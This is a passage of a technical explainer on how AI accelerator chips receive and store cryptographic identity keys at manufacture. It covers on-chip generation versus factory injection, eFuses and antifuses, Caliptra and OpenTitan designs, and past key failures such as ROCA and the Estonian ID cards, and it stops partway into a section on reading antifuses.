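# Provisioning identity keys in AI accelerators at manufacture: fuses, physically unclonable functions and factory injection

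## What an identity key is and how it gets into a chip

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. An identity key is a private cryptographic key that only one chip should hold, and the chip uses it to prove which chip it is. The key comes from the device secret, a random value unique to the chip, which specifications call the unique device secret (UDS). Provisioning means putting that secret into the chip and getting the key certified. Smart-card makers call this personalization.

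The relying party is whoever checks the identity and acts on the result, such as a cloud customer about to send confidential data to a GPU, a chip vendor looking at a warranty return, or an export-control officer. All of them want to know whether an accelerator is genuine and which one it is. cetome's *Unique identity for devices*, a guide for makers of connected products, calls these two separate properties genuineness and uniqueness. Counterfeits are not genuine, and neither are overproduced units, which a contract manufacturer builds beyond the order. Uniqueness fails when two devices share one identity, even if both came off the vendor's own production line.

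### Keys, signatures and certificates

Cryptographic keys of this kind come in pairs. The holder of the private key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, gives the arithmetic for elliptic-curve keys. The private key is a whole number *d* between 1 and *n* − 1, where *n* is a fixed number called the curve's order. The public key is the point *dG*, which is *d* times a fixed starting point *G*. Computing *dG* from *d* is quick, but nobody has published a practical way to recover *d* from *dG* on an ordinary computer for curves of this size.

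The chip does not have to store *d*. An OpenTitan chip feeds a stored random value and a number computed from its root secrets into a deterministic number generator. The chip draws a candidate *c* from the generator, draws again if *c* is larger than *n* − 2, and sets *d* = *c* + 1. The same inputs always give the same key, so anyone who learns the inputs can compute the key.

Anyone can make a public key, so the vendor signs an identity certificate stating that the key belongs to one of its genuine chips. To request a certificate, the chip presents a certificate signing request (CSR). According to Arm's *Use cases and rationale*, a CSR contains the public key and proof that the sender has the matching private key, generally a signature made with that private key. A certification authority, the office or machine that signs for the vendor, then issues the certificate.

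Suppose a customer wants to check a GPU in a rented server. The customer's program sends the chip a random number, called a nonce. The chip signs the nonce and returns the signature along with its certificate. The program checks the certificate against the vendor's root public key, which it already has, and then checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. Because the nonce is new, a signature recorded from an earlier exchange would fail. Ubuntu's *Secure device onboarding* describes a working version in which the server looks up the device's public key in its own records and rejects any nonce older than 600 seconds.

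Such a lookup can replace the vendor's signature. OpenTitan allows a chip to sign its own certificate if the relying party can find it in a trustworthy registry of devices. The relying party must then trust whoever is allowed to add entries to the registry.

Accelerators usually put more links between the identity key and the answer to a customer's challenge. Caliptra is an open-source security block that designers build into a larger chip. CHIPS Alliance published version 2.0 of its specification in July 2025, with AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as contributors. It covers data-centre GPUs and other accelerators. Caliptra's identity key signs a certificate for a second key, which certifies a third, and so on up to the key that the running firmware uses. The identity key itself never signs a customer's challenge. Each certificate carries two signatures, one elliptic-curve and one of a type designed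 to withstand quantum computers. Under a draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, the verifier traces the signing key back to a known vendor root before it looks at anything else in the answer.

A valid response proves only that whatever answered had access to the private key at the time. Whether the key is inside one particular accelerator and nowhere else depends on what happened in the factory.

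### Why a serial number does not suffice

Chips carry readable serial numbers. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes a 256-bit device identifier that the factory writes into one-time memory early on, for instance at wafer test. Half of it records where the hardware came from, and the other half depends on the product. The factory uses the identifier to track parts, and it is also one of the inputs used to compute the chip's cryptographic identity. The identifier is not secret, so anything that has read it once, including a program on a laptop, can repeat it.

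Printed labels are weaker still. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced the indictment of three men for allegedly conspiring to send AI servers to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors say that surveillance cameras filmed one of them, Ting-Wei Sun, and another person using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers (Fortune, 2026). The real servers had allegedly left for China by then. Prosecutors also say that the dummies later passed as the real servers in an audit by the US Department of Commerce. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro who was also indicted, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to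 sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

If an auditor had powered up each server and sent its GPUs a challenge, a dummy working on its own would not have returned a valid answer. This check takes longer than reading stickers, and it works only if the keys are in the chips that the vendor's certificates list for them.

### From design to delivery

An accelerator passes through several companies before anyone can use it, and a secret can enter at most of the stops.

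**Design.** The vendor's engineers describe the circuit and fix its layout. A secret added at this stage is the same in every chip of that design, so it is called a class key. It can't be used to tell one chip from another, but it can be used to hide or authenticate data during provisioning. Caliptra stores the device secret encrypted with a class key.

During fabrication, a foundry prints the layout onto silicon wafers through masks. Every wafer uses the same masks, so the foundry can't use them to assign each chip its own value. However, random variation makes each transistor slightly different. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on that variation, so each chip produces a different, slightly noisy output.

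At wafer test, before a saw cuts the wafer into dies, a test machine lowers fine needles onto each die's contacts, powers the die and marks it if it is faulty. This is the first time the chip runs, so it is the first chance to write data unique to that chip. A tracking identifier is usually written at this stage, and sometimes the device secret is too.

In advanced packaging, the foundry or an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT) mounts the good dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory and joins them with very dense wiring. Assembly normally adds no new secret. But a die that received its secret at wafer test carries it through this step, possibly at another company's site, and some of those dies will be scrapped.

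At **final test**, the test house puts each finished package into a socket and runs it under realistic conditions. Vendors write most secrets at this stage or at wafer test. The chip is now complete, so it can also compute its public key and output a certificate signing request (CSR).

**Board assembly.** A contract manufacturer solders the package to a board and builds the board into a server. Some makers of smaller devices load certificates only at this stage. The cetome guide lists this stage as the default for certificates a device uses with online services, but warns that a device factory is "not a safe place" and is open to overproduction. It advises provisioning the hardware-rooted identity at the chip factory. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* likewise confines the chip's first identity and certificate to manufacturing.

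After delivery, the owner can also add a secret. Caliptra reserves some fuses for a random value chosen by the owner, and the chip derives a second key from that value and the device secret. A thief who copied the device secret before the chip arrived cannot compute this second key.

### Where the secret comes from and how the chip keeps it

Discussions of provisioning often list fuses, PUFs and injection as three routes, which is a little misleading because they do different jobs. Injection supplies a secret, while a one-time fuse, a memory cell that the factory can write once, stores one. A PUF can supply a secret, store one, or do both.

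| | The chip keeps the secret in fuses | The chip relies on a PUF |
|---|---|---|
| **The secret originates on the chip** | A random number generator on the chip draws the secret, and the factory burns it into fuses | The PUF's own output becomes the secret, and the chip recovers it when needed with the help of public correction data, called helper data |
| **The secret comes from outside** | A machine in the factory generates the secret and the tester writes it into fuses | The factory supplies the secret, and the chip stores it encrypted under a key that only its PUF can recover |

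The origin of the secret determines who could have copied it during manufacture, while the way the chip keeps it determines what a thief with the finished chip and a laboratory would have to do to extract the secret. A vendor can handle one well and the other badly, so a data sheet that mentions only "PUF-based identity" leaves out half of what a buyer needs to know.

OpenTitan supports both origins. With self-generation, the secrets never leave the chip, which exports only the public key for certification. With injection, a provisioning appliance generates the secrets and the certificate and loads them into the chip. The appliance normally contains a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that holds signing keys and uses them without revealing them. An HSM produces good random secrets much faster than a small security chip can, which matters because every second of tester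 time on the production line costs money. Caliptra 2.0 offers the same choice. Another text of the specification from CHIPS Alliance also lists a third option, which combines the chip's own random number with a value from the factory.

In Caliptra, a chip can generate its own secret. Fuses in the chip record its lifecycle state, the stage (test, manufacturing, production and so on) that determines which debug and write functions are open. While the state is "manufacturing", the tester sets a request bit through the debug port. At the next power-up, the chip's permanent boot code reads the bit, confirms the state, draws a random value from the on-chip generator and passes it to the fuse controller. The tester then runs the step that burns the value into fuses.

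From then on, at every cold boot, the chip's hardware reads the fuses, decrypts the contents with the class key, derives the identity key pair from the result and wipes the secret. To get the key certified, the tester requests a CSR, waits for a ready flag, reads the CSR from a buffer and forwards it to the vendor's certification authority, which keeps its signing key in an HSM connected to the production line. The certificate expires on 31 December 9999. Nobody can renew the key, so a mistake on the test floor is permanent.

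### Four properties of an ideal identity

The Caliptra specification contains a short threat analysis, and in it CHIPS Alliance lists four properties of an ideal device identity (the "IDevID", or initial device identifier, in the language of the standards):

- It cannot be altered. Only Caliptra itself, in the manufacturing state, may change it.
- It cannot be impersonated by anything other than a Caliptra block in that class of device.
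- It cannot be cloned to further devices of the same class.
- Its private key cannot be extracted.

CHIPS Alliance concedes that Caliptra 1.0 alone did not fully deliver these ideal properties, since someone between the chip and the certification authority could submit their own CSR. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of the CSR, but vendors must still ask whether the equipment that injects secrets could put the same one into several chips or use the class key to leak a secret, and whether a machine on the path to the HSM could alter a request. The specification does not cover the security of factory operations, or testing and initialization at the OSAT. A vendor can therefore adopt the design unchanged and still lose the last three properties on the test floor.

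### Clones, extracted keys, forgeries and relays

A clone is a second device or program that holds the same identity key as a genuine chip. Factory equipment can create one by writing the same device secret into two chips, either because of a software fault or because someone intended it. Someone can also obtain a chip's key and load it elsewhere. A clone's signatures are valid, so a relying party cannot detect it by checking one answer at a time. The duplication shows only when somebody compares records and finds the same identity in two places.

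An extracted key is an identity key, or the device secret behind it, that someone has read out of a chip. The harm comes later, usually when someone uses the key to run a clone. A copy that a dishonest employee kept during injection works just as well, and taking it leaves no mark on the chip.

A forged identity has a valid vendor certificate for a key that is not inside a genuine chip. The simplest way to get one is to add a CSR to the queue or swap one already there. The CSR's proof of possession stops an attacker from submitting someone else's public key, but not from submitting a new one, because an attacker who generates a key pair holds the private half and can prove it. The Open Compute Project draft identifies the same weakness in a standard command for fetching CSRs from devices already in service, where the key being certified signs the request and nothing ties the request to a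 particular device. The draft's remedy is to have the device sign the whole request with a key that already has a certificate. A chip on the test line has no such key yet, so its first certificate is the hardest to protect.

In a relay, a genuine chip answers a challenge on behalf of another machine. For example, an inspector sends a nonce to a server in one country, the server forwards it to an accelerator in another, and the accelerator returns a correct signature. A fresh nonce prevents the server from replaying a recorded answer, but it doesn't prevent a relay, because the accelerator signs the new nonce. All four Caliptra properties still hold, since the key never left its chip and the certificate is accurate. Detecting a relay requires evidence other than the signature, such as how long the answer took or what an inspector finds on opening the case.

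These distinctions matter for export enforcement. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, aims to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require that covered chips sent abroad have a security mechanism "that enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill is one of three on chip security that may go into the annual defence act, and on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a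 slate of chip-export measures for that act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Each of these mechanisms needs a way to tell which chip is which. A location signal gives the position of whatever holds the key, and a company's attestation is a list of identities. An inspector without a cryptographic check has to rely on labels, which is a poor method given that EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports both relabelled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

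## Generating the secret on the chip or injecting it from outside

A vendor has to decide where the device secret will come from before it finishes the chip's design, because adding the hardware or boot code for either method later means a new set of masks. A chip that generates its own secret needs a random number generator in the silicon and permanent boot code to run it. A chip that gets its secret from a machine in the factory needs a way to receive it without exposing it to the tester. The risks also differ, since someone may steal the copy of an injected secret that exists outside the chip, while a secret generated on the chip may turn out to be guessable.

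### Injection leaves a copy outside the chip

An injected secret passes through the tester on its way from the HSM to the chip. OpenTitan trusts neither the foundry nor the OSAT to keep device secrets, so the HSM encrypts the secret for that one chip. Only the chip and the appliance that contains the HSM ever hold the secret in readable form. The appliance must tell a genuine chip from an impostor, and OpenTitan assumes that the foundry and the OSAT do not collude to defeat that check.

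Rambus' *Secure Key Provisioning*, a 2018 leaflet for the company's own provisioning equipment, describes the usual practice as sending keys "in the open without encryption" through contract manufacturers' test equipment. Rambus had a commercial reason to emphasize this weakness, but if a chip did receive its secret this way, the contract manufacturer's test engineers could have copied it.

Vendors have reasons to accept the extra copy. They can test and certify an HSM's generator and replace it if it fails. One HSM can serve a whole production line. Vendors can also compare each new secret with all earlier ones before it goes into a chip. Rambus' system checks for duplicates both at the factory and in the vendor's data centre. The extra copy is unavoidable if a chip and a server authenticate each other with the same symmetric key, because the server needs the key too.

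A vendor that keeps a copy of each device secret can also recompute a chip's public key if it loses its certificate records. Some vendors avoid storing millions of secrets by computing each one from a master key *K* and the chip's identifier, for example as HMAC(*K*, identifier), where HMAC is a standard function whose output looks random to anyone without *K*. But identifiers are public, so a thief who gets *K* can compute every secret derived from it.

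Nobody needs to keep a copy of an accelerator's secret identity key outside the chip, because a relying party uses only the public key. The HSM can erase the secret once the chip confirms receipt, but nobody outside the vendor can verify the erasure.

A chip that receives its secret from outside still needs a good random number generator. An OpenTitan chip uses its own generator to create a temporary key pair, and the HSM encrypts the device secret with the public key. If the generator is predictable, anyone who recorded the exchange can decrypt the secret. The chip may also need random numbers later, because an ordinary elliptic-curve signature uses a new secret number each time, and a few predictable bits in those numbers can reveal the private key. Švenda (2025), in *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited*, lists a flaw of this kind that academics found in Intel's firmware security module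 in 2024.

### The theft of SIM keys, reported in 2015

A SIM card holds a symmetric key that the mobile operator also needs, so card makers used to send operators files full of keys. In February 2015 The Intercept reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the American NSA and British GCHQ had hacked Gemalto to steal such keys. The report, quoted in Statewatch's *NSA-GCHQ* (2015), calls Gemalto the world's largest SIM manufacturer. The agencies searched employees' emails for people with access to the key systems and intercepted keys as they travelled over the internet. According to Muckraker Farm's *The Great SIM Heist* (2015), the GCHQ statistics covered only three months of 2010 and ran to millions of keys.

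Gemalto investigated and concluded that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened". It said that the intruders had breached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale there. The Next Web (2015) reported that Gemalto had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve operators in the documents, including a Somali carrier that had reportedly lost 300,000 keys. This is a reason to doubt that all the keys came from Gemalto, but only a weak reason to doubt the thefts, since the documents also describe operations against other card makers.

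The weak point was the transfer between companies. An accelerator vendor can avoid that step because it has no operator to send secrets to. But a vendor that generates secrets at headquarters and ships them to a packaging house abroad has much the same problem.

### Generation depends on the chip's random numbers

When a chip generates its own secret, no person or machine outside it needs to see the value. In Caliptra the secret is a 512-bit number, and the tester reads only a status bit. The vendor must then trust the generator, the boot code and the foundry that made both. (A foundry could sabotage the generator, which is a matter for the later section on manufacturers.)

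Generating the secret on the chip adds little die area or boot time. CHIPS Alliance puts the whole Caliptra block at about a quarter of a square millimetre, while accelerator dies can exceed 800 square millimetres. At 400 MHz, the block boots and produces its chain of keys in under 200 milliseconds. The vendor does need engineering time to show that the random numbers are good.

**Entropy** measures how hard a value is to guess. Min-entropy, the cautious version, is based on an attacker's best single guess. If the most likely output has probability *p*, the min-entropy is −log₂ *p* bits. A 512-bit secret has 512 bits of entropy only if every value is equally likely. If the generator can start in only 2³² different states, the secret has at most 32 bits of entropy, however random it looks.

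A list of public keys without duplicates is weak evidence that the chips' secrets were generated with good randomness. If a vendor makes *N* chips and each draws its secret uniformly at random from 2^*H* possibilities, the expected number of pairs with the same secret is about *N*²/2^(*H*+1). For ten million chips and 32 bits of entropy, that is more than 11,000 pairs, which anyone with the list would notice. With 48 bits, the expected number falls to 0.18, so the list would probably contain no duplicates. But a thousand GPUs that each tested a million candidates a second could try all 2⁴⁸ secrets in a little over three days.

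On-chip generators usually start from physical noise, such as the jitter of free-running oscillators. The raw bits are biased, so a hash or similar function condenses them. The hash can't add entropy, and its output looks random even if the noise source has failed, so tests must use the raw bits.

**Health tests** check the source of randomness for failures while the chip runs. SP 800-90B, the NIST standard that most US buyers ask for, requires two such tests or equivalents. The first raises an alarm when the same value appears *C* times in a row, with *C* = 1 + ⌈−log₂ *α* / *H*⌉, where *α* is the accepted false-alarm rate and *H* is the claimed entropy per sample. For half a bit per sample and *α* = 2⁻²⁰, the alarm comes at 41 identical values in a row. The second counts how often one value recurs in a longer window, which detects a source that produces one value too often without getting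 stuck on it.

The standard also requires start-up tests on at least 1,024 consecutive samples before the chip uses any output. At *α* = 2⁻²⁰, up to about one good chip in a thousand would fail the repeat test. The vendor can lower *α*, for example to 2⁻⁴⁰, which raises the limit to 81 repeats, or let the chip try again. Unlimited retries are a bad idea because a faulty source will eventually pass.

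Neither test catches a generator that produces the same plausible-looking sequence after every power-up. This is especially worrying in provisioning because a chip on the tester has only just started, and thousands of others have run the same code with the same timing. To detect this fault, NIST specifies a laboratory test in which engineers restart the source 1,000 times, record 1,000 samples each time and compare the sequences.

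Start-up failures happen in deployed devices. In 2012 two teams found that about 0.5% of the RSA keys on secure web servers and 1% of those used for remote logins shared a prime factor with another key, mostly because small devices had generated keys before gathering any randomness. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, reports these figures and describes how Bernstein and colleagues recovered at least 184 private keys of Taiwanese citizen cards in 2013. Švenda's list includes a 2019 flaw in certified YubiKey login tokens, which the maker found itself. The tokens' power-up self-test left predictable data in the buffer that supplied the first random numbers.

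### ROCA, 2017: good random numbers, weak keys

A chip can have a sound generator and still produce weak keys. An RSA private key depends on two secret primes whose product is public, and finding large primes is slow on a smart card. Infineon's software library therefore used a shortcut called Fast Prime. Nemec and colleagues worked out its structure from keys that the cards had exported. Every prime had the form

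*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of the first few dozen or more primes, and *k* and *a* are random. A number built this way is never divisible by any of those small primes, so the card wastes less time on bad candidates. But *M* is nearly as large as *p*, which leaves little room for randomness. In a 512-bit key, each 256-bit prime has only 99 bits of entropy: 37 from *k* and 62 from *a*.

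The researchers adapted an existing method for recovering a prime from partial information about it. The attacker needs only the public key. Breaking a 2048-bit key would take at most about 141 years on one processor core, or half that on average, and the work is easy to split across machines. On rented computers, the worst case would cost about $40,000. The researchers told Infineon in February 2017 and published in October. They estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw. Many of these had the library in read-only memory, where no update could fix it.

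According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, Germany's information security agency had certified the function without finding the weakness. Infineon also makes security modules for PCs. It says the flaw did not affect their endorsement keys, which serve as identity keys, because it had created them during production with the slower method.

Elliptic-curve keys are safe from this mistake because almost any random number in the right range is a valid private key, so the chip doesn't have to search for primes. A vendor should still examine finished keys from sample chips, because every ROCA card would have passed tests of its noise source.

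### Estonian cards: a broken promise about the method

Nemec and colleagues found the ROCA flaw in 55% of the keys they sampled from Estonia's national identity cards. A different problem with the cards had come to light earlier the same year. Estonia's contract with Gemalto, which made the cards, required each card to generate its own keys and never release the private ones. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs (2020) describes how he searched the public certificates and found different people's cards with the same private key, which allowed the holders to impersonate each other. Cards that generated their own keys properly would not match by chance, so these keys must have been generated outside the cards and loaded onto them.

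Parsovs told the authorities in February 2017. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reported that the Estonian firm Cybernetica then compared the public keys' statistical traits and concluded that equipment outside the chip had generated the keys of 74,581 cards. Cybernetica's Arne Ansper guessed that Gemalto wanted to save time, because a card can take minutes to generate an RSA key. The cards had been renewed at police service points between July 2012 and July 2017, and about 12,500 were still valid when the police announced that they would revoke the certificates (ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*). Gemalto denied any violation. The police sued it for €152 million in September 2018, according to ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*.

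These keys were not mathematically weak, and the authorities knew of no misuse. But Ansper doubted that anyone could ever find out whether copies had been stolen. Harrik wrote in an article on Parsovs' doctoral thesis that security audits had missed the practice for five years.

### Intel's two root secrets

A vendor can use different methods for different secrets in the same chip. Intel's SGX, a processor feature, runs a program in a protected area that even the operating system can't read. Intel's engineers explained in 2016 that each SGX processor has two root secrets in its fuses. An HSM in an offline Intel facility generates one of them, the root provisioning key, and Intel keeps a copy. Intel's servers hold values derived from this key, so a processor can prove to them that it is genuine and obtain new attestation keys after a security update.

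The second, the root seal key, protects data that programs store on the machine, and Intel doesn't need a copy. The engineers wrote that Intel attempts to erase all traces of it from the production line, so that each key can be assumed to exist only in its own processor. Customers have to trust Intel to do this.

Vendors can also have the chip generate a random value *r*₁, receive a second value *r*₂ from the HSM, and hash the two together to form the secret. An attacker then has to guess *r*₁ and steal *r*₂. Nemec and colleagues recommend shared generation for the same reason, and cite a scheme by Parsovs in which the manufacturer and the cardholder each contribute half of an RSA key.

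### Choosing a method

If an accelerator's identity relies on public-key certificates, generating the secret on the chip is the better default, as long as the vendor has tested the random number generator at start-up. Mixing an on-chip secret with an injected one is worth the extra effort if the vendor doubts either the generator or the factory.

| | Injection | Generation on the chip | Mixing both |
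|---|---|---|---|
| **Who ever holds the secret** | The chip and the HSM, plus anyone with the vendor's copy or access to an unencrypted tester | Only the chip | Only the chip; the HSM holds one ingredient |
| **What the vendor must trust** | The HSM, its operators, the delivery channel and any promise of deletion | The noise source, the boot code and the foundry | At least one ingredient must stay secret and unpredictable |
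| **Test time and circuitry** | A secure exchange with each chip and an HSM within reach of the line | A tested generator in the silicon, and a short wait for start-up tests | Both sets of costs |
| **If it fails** | A thief can clone every chip in the stolen file, or every chip made if the master key leaks | An attacker can compute keys from public data, often for a whole design | A theft or a weak generator alone is not enough |
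| **When to choose it** | A server must share the key, or the chip has no good generator | Relying parties need only the public key | The chips are valuable and the vendor can afford two checks |

### Evidence an outsider can ask for

A chip's certificate and signatures don't reveal which method the factory used. RSA keys sometimes did: Švenda and colleagues collected more than 60 million key pairs from 22 software libraries and 16 smart cards, and found small biases that pointed to the library behind a key. A properly random elliptic-curve key has no such bias, so the statistical method that exposed the Estonian cards would not work on Caliptra chips. An outsider has to ask for other evidence:

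- **The configuration.** "Uses Caliptra" does not answer the question. The built-in generation routine exists only in what CHIPS Alliance calls subsystem mode, and even there the vendor may supply the secret from outside.
- **The provisioning software**, with its source code and a list of the versions that the vendor signed for production. OpenTitan chips refuse unsigned provisioning software, so the list should be short.
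- **HSM and tester logs.** If the chips generate their own secrets, the HSM should have signed certificates and sent out no device secrets. Since the vendor controls the logs, a visitor should also choose some untouched chips and watch them go through the line.
- Raw samples from the noise source, including restart data at several temperatures and voltages, together with the alarm limits and the rule for chips that fail.
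- **The full list of public keys.** A search for duplicates takes minutes, and a match is serious even though a clean result proves little.

If the vendor injects secrets, the outsider should also ask whether they are derived from a master key, who can use that key, and when the HSM erases its copies of the secrets.

Certification reports are unlikely to settle the matter. Švenda complains that users don't know what the laboratory tested. When he looked into independent testing of a newer Estonian card, the design files were unavailable, and samples, if available at all, came with a confidentiality agreement that barred publication. A large customer can do better by requiring access to samples and raw data in the purchase contract.

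## Storing the secret in one-time fuses

Once a chip has generated or received its device secret, it has to store the secret for years without power. Flash memory can do this, but it complicates manufacturing. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding flash to a 90 nm process takes eleven extra masks. Common types of one-time fuse need no extra masks, so they are the usual choice for a large logic chip.

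### How a fuse holds a bit

An eFuse stores a bit in a narrow link that conducts well until the chip drives a large current through it. In one common type, the link is a strip of polysilicon coated with silicide, a compound of silicon and metal that carries most of the current. The large current pushes the silicide towards one end and leaves the poorly conducting polysilicon behind. Zonenberg and colleagues cite a design whose resistance rises from 150 ohms to more than 3,000. To read the bit, a sensing circuit passes a small current through the link and compares its resistance with a reference. Other eFuses use a metal wire that melts and breaks.

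An antifuse starts as an insulator. The modern kind is a transistor in which part of the insulation under the gate is thinner than the rest. A high voltage breaks through the thin part and leaves a permanent conducting path. To read a cell, the chip raises the voltage on its gate. A written cell passes that voltage to its output line, while the line of a blank cell stays low.

| | eFuse | Antifuse |
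|---|---|---|
| **Writing** | A large current, at a voltage above the normal supply | About 6 to 10.5 volts across the insulator, usually from a circuit on the chip |
| **Size** | Larger, because each cell needs a transistor wide enough for the writing current | As small as one transistor |
| **Typical fault** | The link breaks only partly, so the reading is marginal | The breakdown is too weak to conduct reliably |
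| **Under a microscope** | An electron microscope shows the gap or the missing silicide | Written and blank cells look the same in an ordinary electron microscope |

Foundries and their circuit suppliers offer both eFuses and antifuses on advanced process nodes. Polysilicon links went out of use when metal gates replaced polysilicon ones at around 28 nm, so eFuses on newer nodes generally use metal. If a data sheet lists only "one-time programmable memory", the chip could use either type. A buyer who worries about laboratory attacks should ask which type it is, and shouldn't assume that antifuses are safe.

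### Correcting errors and preventing later writes

A single wrong bit in the device secret produces a completely different identity key, so the chip's certificate no longer matches. If each fuse had a one-in-a-million chance of reading wrongly at some point in the chip's life, then with 512 fuses and no protection, about one chip in 2,000 would lose its identity.

Vendors can write each bit to several fuses and take a majority vote, or add check bits. For a 16-bit word, five check bits can correct one error, and adding a sixth also allows two errors to be detected. A word then fails only if at least two of its 22 fuses are wrong. For a 512-bit secret stored in 32 such words, the risk of failure falls to about one chip in 135 million. This figure assumes that faults are independent, but a weak voltage supply can spoil a whole row. Factories therefore read the fuses back after writing, preferably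 with a stricter threshold than the chip will use in service.

A word stored with check bits is hard to change later because fuses go only from 0 to 1, and new data usually requires some check bits to return to 0. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* warns that writing a word twice can make the chip useless. The fuse controller, the circuit that handles all reads and writes, rejects a write to a location that already holds data. A reset during a write can also corrupt the word, so the test program must record which words it has finished.

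The controller divides the fuses into partitions that the factory can lock separately. When a secret partition is complete, OpenTitan's hardware computes a 64-bit digest, a short fingerprint of the contents, and burns it next to them. The digest also locks the partition against further writes, but only after the next reset. If the tester writes to the partition before that reset, the contents will no longer match the digest and the chip will fail its integrity check.

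After start-up, the controller can keep comparing its working copy with the digest and with the fuses. This detects ageing fuses and tampering with the copy.

The reference layout in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* gives separate partitions to the 64 bytes from which the chip obtains its device secret and to each of the four 8-byte slots for the owner's random value. The factory can therefore lock its own partition and leave the owner's slots open. If it forgets to, someone with write access could burn more zeros to ones in the factory's partition and destroy the chip's identity. An auditor can check that the partition is locked by asking the vendor to attempt a write on a few finished chips.

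### From the fuses to the identity key

Caliptra's specification calls the encrypted device secret in the fuses the UDS seed. The key that decrypts it, the obfuscation key, is 256 bits long and comes from outside the fuses. At each cold boot, the chip goes through these steps:

1. Hardware copies the encrypted seed from the fuse controller into shadow registers, which hold a working copy while the power is on. CHIPS Alliance requires that no updatable software anywhere on the chip can read the secret fuses.
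2. The permanent boot code starts a decryption engine and tells it where to put the result. The engine receives the obfuscation key over dedicated wires and decrypts the seed with AES, a standard cipher, in four blocks of 128 bits.
3. The engine writes the device secret into the key vault, a set of 24 slots described in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*. The microcontroller running the boot code cannot read the slots. It can only tell a cryptographic circuit to use one, and flags on each slot limit which circuits may do so.
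4. Those circuits derive the identity key pairs. If a circuit takes a key from the vault, software cannot read the output of that derivation, which can go only to another slot.
5. The boot code clears the secret and wipes the obfuscation key and the encrypted seed from the registers. The hardware loads the obfuscation key again only after a power cycle.

Malicious firmware loaded later in the boot therefore cannot access the device secret or the private identity key. But the chip's test circuits could bypass this protection. A scan chain links a chip's registers so that a tester can shift their contents out and look for manufacturing faults. If the registers holding the obfuscation key were on the chain, the tester could read the key, so CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* tells designers to leave those registers off the chain. The surrounding chip must also signal Caliptra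 for 5,000 clock cycles (12.5 microseconds at 400 MHz) before scanning starts, so that Caliptra has time to erase its secrets. When debug access opens, the hardware replaces the secrets with fixed dummy values.

The integration specification also lists the evidence a vendor should produce for each requirement. The vendor should test on silicon that the debug paths that read fuses are disabled in production. A "statement of conformance" is enough for shielding the fuse block and for protecting the circuits that supply the obfuscation key. A customer who wants more evidence than that statement has to ask for the design review or commission a laboratory.

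### What a class key protects

The obfuscation key is usually a class key. Engineers set it in a late design change, just before the layout goes to the mask makers, so that few people see it. Once the masks are made, changing the key requires new ones. CHIPS Alliance lets each company decide whether to pick a new key when it revises a chip. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* similarly lists the fuse-scrambling keys among the random constants that the chip's maker must regenerate before manufacture.

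The chip computes its device secret as *S* = *D*(*K*, *C*), where *D* is AES decryption, *K* is the class key and *C* is the contents of the fuses. When a Caliptra chip generates its own secret, it draws *C* at random, so *S* never has to be encrypted. For a fixed *K*, each *C* gives a different *S*, so a random *C* gives an equally random *S*.

This helps protect the identity key in the factory, because a test engineer who injects *C*, or copies it from a log, cannot compute the key without *K*. Someone who reads only the fuses of a finished chip cannot compute it either.

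The protection is weak against anyone who can study one chip at length. If, for example, finding *K* costs $1 million and obtaining each chip's *C* costs $5,000, the first hundred identities cost $1.5 million and the next hundred cost $500,000. If the *C* values come from a stolen tester log, the cost per chip is close to zero, and taking apart one chip exposes every chip in the log. CHIPS Alliance says that any key built into the design should be treated as having low value, falling to zero within "a number of quarters". A supply-chain attacker can destroy one chip to get the key, and its loss will not raise an alarm.

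With a class key, someone on the production line can also give two chips the same identity key by writing the same *C* into both, without knowing *K*, because both chips decrypt *C* to the same *S*. If each chip had a different key, the same *C* would give two different secrets.

| What the attacker can do | Class key | Different key in each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Read one chip's fuses | The secret stays hidden | The secret stays hidden |
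| Read one chip's fuses and extract the key from another chip | The secret is exposed | The secret stays hidden |
| Write the same fuse contents into two chips | The chips are clones | The chips have different secrets |
| Read the fuses and extract the key from the same chip | The secret is exposed | The secret is exposed |

If a separate key for each chip were stored in other fuses, those fuses would need the same protection. CHIPS Alliance therefore prefers to take the obfuscation key from a PUF (see the next section). "Caliptra with encrypted fuses" can describe either arrangement, so a buyer has to ask which one the vendor built.

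### Reading the fuses of the RP2350

Until recently, many engineers treated antifuses as unreadable. Zonenberg and colleagues at the security firm IOActive quote a supplier's claim that reading even a few bits was "virtually impossible". They also know of a security-testing firm whose policy was to assume that attackers could read eFuses but not antifuses.

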